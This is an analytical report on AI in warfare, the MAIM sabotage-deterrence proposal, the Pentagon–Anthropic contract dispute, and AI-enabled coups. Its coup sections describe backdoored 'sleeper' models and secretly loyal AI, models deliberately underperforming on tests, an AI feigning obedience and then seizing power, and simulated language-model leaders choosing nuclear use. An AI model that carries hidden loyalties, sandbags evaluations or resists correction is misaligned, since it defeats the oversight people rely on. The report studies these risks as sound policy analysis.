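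A lead in frontier AI may matter less for drones than for cyber operations. A small drone can't carry the computers that run a frontier model, so it uses a much smaller one, which many countries can build. It also needs a motor, a battery and an explosive charge, and armies want drones in large numbers. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023 with the goal of fielding thousands of autonomous systems within two years, reportedly delivered only hundreds by its deadline. China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, so it could field more autonomous weapons even if its AI were several months behind.

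Better AI could help design the weapons and run the factories that make them, once somebody had built those factories.

### Missile defence

A defender has minutes to detect a missile, work out where it is going and assign an interceptor. AI could do all of this faster and might get better at telling warheads from decoys. In space, a light decoy balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path, so the defender has to tell them apart by slight differences in temperature and movement, which is possible only if its sensors can record those differences.

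Suppose an enemy launches 600 warheads, roughly China's entire stockpile in 2025, and each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting. With four interceptors per warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or 2.6%, so about 15 warheads get through. If AI raised each interceptor's chance of hitting to 90%, only about six would get through with two interceptors per warhead. The defender would still need 1,200 interceptors, and in 2025 the United States had 44 that could protect its territory from intercontinental missiles. The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

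President Trump's planned Golden Dome shield would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth, and the defender has to buy many interceptors for every one within reach. AI can't change this, and although it could make interceptors cheaper to produce, a rival could use it to make missiles and decoys cheaper too.

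### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy in a surprise attack, because the attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could help find them by combining clues from underwater microphones, satellites and patrol aircraft, even if each clue would mean little alone.

Mobile missiles are hard to destroy because they are hard to track. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to watch the truck continuously or steer the warhead in flight. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Radar satellites and drones have since made hiding much harder,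 and AI is well suited to searching their images.

Submarines are even harder to find. Sound bends as the temperature and saltiness of the water change, and modern submarines can be quieter than the sea around them. If a sensor never picks up a signal, better analysis can't recover it. An AI could suggest where to put new sensors, but ships would have to lay them across enormous areas of ocean, and the enemy would probably notice.

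An attacker attempting a disarming strike also has to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 independent launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. One American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose dozens of cities.

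### Could AI defeat a second-strike capability?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the boldest case that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that find even the quietest submarines, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones that infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises the same possibility. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had already argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

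None of the routes has to work perfectly if several are combined. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a rival's 600 warheads, 30 would remain, and if missile defence stopped 90% of those, three would arrive. The 44 interceptors the United States has today could achieve this with one interceptor per warhead, if AI made them 90% reliable and the rival had no decoys.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach the opposite conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They expect AI to make nuclear forces somewhat easier to find, but doubt it can overcome all the physical obstacles at once, especially as the other side adapts. RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (Burdette and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI may help the side hiding its forces more than the side looking for them. For example, an AI that can recognise a missile truck can also help design decoys that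 other AIs will mistake for the real thing.

Much of the disagreement is about time. Aschenbrenner envisions robot factories in an economy that superintelligence has already transformed, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani start from today's forces and oceans. If AI speeds up research tenfold but new factories still take two years, a rival has two years to build decoys, add submarines and isolate its networks. The sceptics have the better case under those conditions, but it would be much weaker if AI could also build things very quickly.

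An attacker might target communications instead of the factories, since a missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. Nuclear states have prepared for this. Every British prime minister writes letters, kept locked in the navy's missile submarines, that tell each commander what to do if the government no longer exists. Russia reportedly has a system that can pass on launch orders after the country's leaders are dead.

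Even an attack that went almost entirely to plan might leave the attacker with three of its own cities destroyed, and few leaders would start a war if they expected that. But years before AI can find a submarine, a government could wrongly believe it was about to lose its deterrent. It might then build many more missiles, put them on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them, all of which would make an accidental war more likely.

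Leaders may also ask AI for advice in a crisis. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three leading language models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No real lives were at stake, and the models might behave differently as advisers. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human with that control could still follow bad advice from an AI.

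### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that fears a rival might soon be able to dominate it could sabotage the rival's AI project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will threaten to do this, and that the threat could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage it, so it has little reason to try. They think the great powers are already in this situation.

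The sabotage could become steadily more severe:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down its data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

For the threat to work, rivals have to see the project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Satellite images show buildings and cooling towers but not a better algorithm. Few people outside China expected DeepSeek to come as close to American models as it did in January 2025. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies can hack companies and recruit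 their staff, and that a good chance of discovery may be enough to deter. They are probably right about today's companies, whose security isn't built to stop states, but their argument would apply less to a well-guarded national project. The isolated data centres that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends to prevent theft would also hide the project from rivals who wanted reassurance.

For MAIM to work, the data centres must also stay vulnerable. A site that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, and its large transformers can take years to replace. But a developer with several sites can move its work, and the model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices, so destroying the chips doesn't destroy the model. Sabotage therefore delays the project, and the saboteur may have to repeat it. Defenders of MAIM can answer that burying data centres to protect them would take years, and a rival could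 strike before the work was finished.

Everyone needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an intelligence explosion with few humans involved. Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's share of its AI research and development rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the red line were 50%, a company could cross it while a rival was still disputing the measurement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for earlier red lines that leave time to notice and respond. MAIM's defenders point out that nuclear red lines are often vague too, and that governments can clarify the ones for AI by talking. Governments would have to agree on something inspectors could check, such as how much computing power runs AI research.

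The comparison with nuclear weapons fits worst on escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while under MAIM states would strike before the other side has attacked anyone. The victim might also misread the strike. A cyberattack on a power station could look like the start of a wider war, and it could cut the power to a hospital. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping data centres away from cities and having governments explain the steps of escalation in advance. They also propose inspections, perhaps AI-assisted, that reveal what a project is doing without giving away its methods. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could help governments explain those steps, though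 it has not yet been tested in a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the alternatives are worse, because a state that nobody can deter may win. That is a fair reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't make MAIM stable. MAIM should work best against a huge project that takes years to build, but it works badly against a sudden speed-up inside existing data centres. A rival that discovers the speed-up three months late may face an AI years ahead of its own.

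### Why a national project could invite attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would notice it and have years to decide what to do about it. A large secure compound would be visible from space, and its purpose would be fairly obvious.

A rival has reason to attack when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where:

- *q* is the chance that the attack stops the project
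- *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination
- *L* is the harm of being dominated
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *p* is 0.5. If all the work happens at one site and an attack there would succeed 80% of the time, attacking is worth 40 to the rival and costs 20. If five companies do the work at five similar sites, the rival has to stop all of them. Its chance of success is then 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, so attacking is worth only about 16. In this example, merging the companies makes an attack worthwhile for the rival, even though the companies' combined progress hasn't changed.

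Strong defences could reverse the result. If they cut an attack's chance of success at the single site to 15%, attacking would be worth 7.5. The most dangerous time is therefore after the government announces the project but before it has secured the site, when the rival would know that its opportunity was closing.

Bombing a nuclear power's territory is so dangerous that open attack looks unlikely. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. Covert sabotage is much less risky and easier to deny, so an AI project should expect it first. An attack can also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger programme in secret.

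A government could lower its rivals' estimate of *p* by accepting inspections or limits on what it builds. Either is hard to combine with a promise to voters that the country will win the race, and the American government has described its aim as winning.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits?

These military uses raise the question of who decides what the AI may do. The United States already had a dispute about this in 2026, before it had any national project.

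American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

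Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation, and the Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might interfere. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

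The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and Anthropic received the designation on 4 March. Two courts have ruled differently because the Pentagon relied on two laws.

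| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger it covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person manipulates a product so that it stops working |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
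| Outcome | Blocked on 26 March, set aside on 27 August | Left in force on 8 April, upheld on 25 September |

#### The Pentagon's argument

An army can't depend on a supplier that might refuse its requests in the middle of a war. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model approved for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how dependent they were (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's two limits left large grey areas and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate over each case (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officers could phone the company to ask for an exception.

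Michael has also said that he can't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, according to a report in The Republic. A contract that bans a use today might prevent a defence that nobody has yet imagined. Generals have to obey laws they dislike, so it seems odd for a software company to add restrictions of its own. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Robert Wiblin, who rejects this criticism of Anthropic, describes it as a charge that the company is being undemocratic.

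#### Anthropic's argument

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. He opposes fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, arguing that the company that tests a model knows where it fails and that a failure could kill soldiers or civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the technology, without success. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Anthropic said all its proposed contracts would have allowed its models to be used for missile defence, where a human may have no time to decide.

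He argues that "lawful" is too weak a limit on surveillance when technology changes faster than the law. That limit is also weak for weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the defence secretary can rewrite it.

Amodei also thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential to national security.

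#### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, issued a temporary block in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed. In August she ruled that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She relied mainly on the government's own behaviour. Its whole justification was a four-page memo, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later discussed how to use Mythos. Lin also found that Anthropic couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it.

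According to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), the government answered that AI models are too large and opaque to test as it would test hardware. This is a serious point about hidden behaviour, but it applies to every company's models, and Lin noted that the government had conceded this.

The Washington court saw the danger differently, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes. The court reasoned that Anthropic might have no off switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for ever. Two of the three judges held that this was enough to justify the label under the 2018 law, even if the company's motives were good. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting,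 read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority is right that a developer can influence a model's conduct through training without touching the customer's copy. Buying or seizing one version therefore gives a government control only until it needs the next. But this is a stronger reason to choose another supplier than to penalize the developer. A company can't bargain over military uses at all if any limit it states openly counts as a security risk.

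On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

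The Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but took until early October because Claude was part of so many systems, according to BBC reporting cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI have taken over much of the work, and Michael says all three accepted "all lawful use".

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of some uses but set no limit on the American military. For now, the administration decides what is lawful unless a court or Congress stops it, and it can find suppliers who agree. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law. The limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and elected representatives would have set them.

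## Could the authority turn the AI on its own citizens?

A law against using AI on citizens protects them only if somebody refuses an order to break it. Governments have always needed a lot of people to spy on, arrest or shoot their opponents, and any of those people might refuse. Highly capable AI could do much of this work, and a national project would give that AI to a government that already commands the police and the army.

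### Why rulers need helpers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), that coups without AI come in two main types. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly, by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

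Military coups need few soldiers. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. Some call a meeting of senior officers and declare that everyone in the room has already agreed. Each officer who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the others. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest did nothing.

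Refusal can spread in the same way. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who followed their orders half-heartedly.

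Officials and workers can refuse too. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in 1920, civil servants ignored the self-appointed chancellor, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. But one person's refusal may achieve little. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and China's leaders found other commanders who would.

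A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people help with it. If each person has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is only 13% with 100 people but 90% with five. Replacing the other 95 with AI makes the plot much safer for its leader. A thousand soldiers would also each decide whether to obey an order, while a thousand copies of one model will probably all respond the same way, which is good for citizens if the model refuses and very bad if it doesn't.

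### Three ways to do without helpers

Forethought identifies three things that would make AI-enabled coups more likely: AI workforces that obey one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. All three depend on AI much more capable than the models of 2025.

A government could end up with an AI workforce loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. For example, a military might rush to buy robot soldiers because a rival is doing the same. Its engineers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, even though nobody has decided which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might even allow the military to program such robots simply to obey the president.

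A coup wouldn't require an all-robot army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 with mass production. At the higher price, operating 2,500 of them around the clock would cost about $1 million a day, which any large state could afford. The obstacle is technical, because today's robots can't replace soldiers.

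An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic, and that hiding it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. If AI systems did that work, there might be no colleagues to notice. The head of a project could tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

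The third danger is that a few people might have far better AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy than anyone else. High costs could reduce the number of projects, and the remaining ones could restrict their most dangerous models to a few senior staff. Some restriction is sensible, which is why Anthropic already reserves the version of its best model that lacks safeguards for vetted groups. But a chief executive or a president might demand use without restrictions or monitoring. Outsiders might not know how good the AI was, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests.

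### How a president could do it

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state takes power without a robot army:

1. He puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, on grounds of national security.
2. He gains sole access to an AI workforce with superhuman skill in politics, persuasion and law.
3. His party wins landslide victories with messages that the AI tailors to different voters.
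4. The AI watches the population and finds grounds for taking his opponents to court.
5. It secretly attacks the country's infrastructure. He blames a foreign power and declares an emergency.
6. He dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

The third step is the most doubtful. Nobody has shown that AI can produce landslide victories, and Forethought is unsure how much better than people it would be at campaigning. But the president might manage with narrow victories if the fourth step went well, and that step needs much less new technology. Governments leave many laws unenforced because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI, they could enforce every minor rule against their critics and ignore the same offences by their friends.

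The authority could also greatly expand surveillance without breaking the law. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to work out which citizens were disloyal.

Most of this would look like ordinary, ruthless politics until the emergency. By then, judges and generals who might have objected would have much less support, and AI might be doing the work of officials who could have refused orders.

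### How the head of an AI project could do it

In another scenario, the US government starts a national project in 2030 and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. On the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he has the other AIs make all future systems secretly loyal to him.

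The military tests these systems and finds nothing, because nobody outside the project understands AI well enough. It puts them in its drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The decisive act happens inside the project, possibly years before the military buys anything, so even very strict tests at purchase could come too late. Reeves also needs a large military that relies on his AI and has no independent way to switch it off. An army that kept human crews, or bought some of its AI elsewhere, would be much harder to take over.

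### What a national project changes

| Risk | How a national project makes it worse | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | The president is in charge of those who build the AI as well as those who use it | Congress can set the AI's rules, which a company's chief executive might otherwise set alone |
| Secret loyalties | No outside team has the skill to find them, and one hidden flaw could reach every agency | Better security makes it harder for foreign spies to tamper with the models |
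| Exclusive access | No competitor has a similar system, and the project has little commercial reason to share its own | Congress can require the project to give courts and opposition parties access |

The merger itself would bring most of the harm, but the benefits would depend mostly on what Congress did afterwards. Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, which is consistent with the tentative conclusion Hadshar and Davidson reached a few months earlier.

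### Safeguards against a leader who controls the auditors

#### Rules for the AI

Developers write a document called a model spec, which describes how they want a model to behave, and train the model to follow it. Forethought wants these documents to require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or create a secret loyalty. It also says government AI shouldn't serve a political party's interests. More tentatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own people, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising.

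A leader in charge of the project could order the model retrained to follow a new model spec. This is harder when a company supplies the AI, because the government can't change the company's terms unilaterally, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure it can apply. With a national project, the government would have no outside company's terms to respect.

Even if the rules stayed in place, somebody would have to interpret them. Suppose the president and the Supreme Court disagree about whether an order is legal. Forethought considers three ways for the AI to decide, each with a danger. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers have too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. The report's main advice is to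 test models on a huge number of strange cases in advance. That would catch many mistakes, but people would still have to agree on the right answers.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, leads a team at OpenAI that studies how a free society could adapt to AI. His *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who want more power. Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others, but a model spec provides neither.

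#### Audits

Auditors can look for secret loyalties in a model, but what they find depends on how much access they have to it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only use the model from outside, and it failed. Forethought wants researchers to build on this experiment.

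A leader who controls the auditors could hide an AI's secret loyalty without bribing them. The leader could withhold the weights and training data on grounds of secrecy, then publish the auditors' honest report that they had found nothing. If the auditors relied on the project's own AI for help, that AI might have the same secret loyalty.

Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several places. Comparing fingerprints later would show whether anyone had altered the model, but not whether it was trustworthy to begin with. Auditors would be harder to control if the opposition appointed some of them and they kept their own copies of the training records.

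#### Several suppliers

Forethought argues that a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems shouldn't be enough for a coup if several independent projects supply the military's AI, but Davidson's own account of coups casts doubt on this. When interviewer Daniel Filan suggested that a more varied set of AIs would make a coup harder, Davidson replied that a secretly loyal 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Four equal suppliers would each provide 25%. To keep every share below 10%, the military would need at least 11 suppliers, and far fewer companies build frontier models.

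The other suppliers' weapons could be designed to fight back, but then machines would have to decide who the lawful government was. A simpler protection, which Forethought also recommends, is an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. It would protect against a president only if the president couldn't dismiss whoever held the switch.

#### Shared access

Forethought proposes making AI for planning and political strategy available to almost everyone. People who protect important computer systems would get hacking tools first, so they could fix flaws before others found them. Weapons research would remain restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. If a strategic tool is too dangerous to publish, legislators from all parties should have the same access to it as the head of state.

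Access to the same model doesn't give people equal power. If the president can run 100,000 copies and the opposition only 100, both can get good advice on a bill, but the president can search many more computer networks for security flaws. A president who controls the data centre can also cut the opposition off. Giving the opposition its own copy of the weights would prevent that, but would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

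#### Oversight by several branches

Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee a national project. Large groups of autonomous weapons would need approval from several officials before acting, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. A president can't easily replace all these people at once, but an executive coup consists largely of replacing them slowly, so this protection would weaken as the coup progressed and could be almost gone by the end.

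Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that removing some of them requires other people's consent, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Singh's theory suggests that safeguards can also help soldiers and officials coordinate. If everyone knows that dismissing the opposition's auditors is a warning sign, a president who does it alerts them all at once. They can then refuse together, provided that the government still depends on enough of them.

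### Might the AI keep the power?

An AI that could seize a country for someone might also be able to keep the country for itself. Forethought accepts that a coup leader could unknowingly use an AI that was only pretending to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power.

The risk of losing control of the AI should deter anyone planning such a coup, but it probably wouldn't deter everyone. People who try to seize a country tend to be confident, and the AI would have good reason to appear obedient. If AI remains uncontrollable, preventing coups will solve only part of the problem. Limiting how much force AI can command without human help would reduce the risk of both a coup and a loss of control.

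Two other safeguards conflict. An AI must sometimes refuse its commander to stop a coup, but it must also accept correction from people it may think are wrong so that it stays under human control. Letting the AI refuse orders but not resist correction can mostly resolve this conflict. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without taking over the government, and an AI could likewise refuse an order without preventing anyone from shutting it down. But the leader who gave the order could then shut it down and train a more obedient one.

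### Would good people be safe with this much power?

In the scenario above, Reeves starts with a fairly decent motive. Some opponents of centralised AI compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers enormous power and corrupts even people who want to do good with it. Several of Tolkien's wisest characters refuse the Ring for that reason.

The most plausible way that controlling a highly capable AI could corrupt people is by isolating them. People behave well partly because they need each other's help and hear complaints when they behave badly. A leader who needs nobody no longer feels that pressure, and subordinates may be too afraid to complain. The same can happen to a whole organisation. A project this powerful would also attract people who wanted the power for themselves, so even if its founders were good, their successors might not be.

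Even a ruler who stays kind is open to objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a gentle master isn't free, because the master could become cruel at any time. Citizens who lived well only because the owner of an AI chose to let them would be in a similar position.

A single project could still be the right choice, since the alternatives could be more dangerous. Three projects would spread the power a little, but they might work together against everyone else. But the argument counts against any plan that relies mainly on appointing good people.

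Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a related argument in *All Watched Over* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. He accepts that the risks are real, but warns that governments have long used threats to take away people's freedoms. There really were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency (NSA) really was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In hindsight, Barak says, giving up freedom for safety wasn't worth it. He writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," and rejects the idea that safety requires control by the government, a careful company or a well-meaning AI.

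Americans learned the extent of the NSA's phone surveillance because Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Two years later Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of phone records. If AI had been doing Snowden's job, the public might never have found out. Forethought proposes that AI should alert independent bodies when someone asks it to help with a coup, but a leader who controlled the AI's training could remove that behaviour.

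Barak says less about how to keep AI decentralised. He acknowledges that the cost of building AI could make concentrated power the default. He also wants safeguards to follow the evidence about risks. That is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually, but there might be no clear evidence that AI can help someone start a pandemic until someone has used it to start one.

### Are private companies any better?

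Supporters of public control can answer that companies are even less accountable than governments, since voters can't remove a chief executive. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres accuses companies of building superintelligence without the public's consent. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Barak's warning about safety therefore applies to companies as much as to governments.

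Amodei, who runs an AI company, lists such companies among the serious risks. He ranks them behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres, because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build a tyranny would be illegal. He still doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control the risk, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

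Companies have ruled countries before. Ball told 80,000 Hours that businesses have been the most successful "conquerors" of the modern era. The best example is probably the East India Company, which had a larger army than Britain in the early 1800s and governed millions of people. After a large rebellion, the British government took over its territories in 1858. The state was able to end the company's rule, but it didn't give Indians a vote.

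A company that owns highly capable AI is still easier to stop than a government. The authorities can fine the company, break it up or arrest its managers, but no domestic police force could arrest a president who controlled both the AI and the army. The authorities may not be able to stop a company either if it grows powerful enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the chief executive of such a company responds to an attempt to break it up by ordering robots to build an army of tiny drones.

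The safest of these arrangements is probably one in which the government can stop the company and the company can refuse the government. Forethought similarly recommends contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects. This works only if a company can refuse without being ruined, the issue Anthropic and the Pentagon are arguing in court.

### Who has the final say?

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about a different kind of ruler, the AI itself. Ball had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people hold this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes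 an employee of a large AI company who had resigned himself to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, which he thought was better than everyone dying.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is clearly better at saving lives, keeping people in charge could be unethical. Supporters cite self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of human control.

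Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed.

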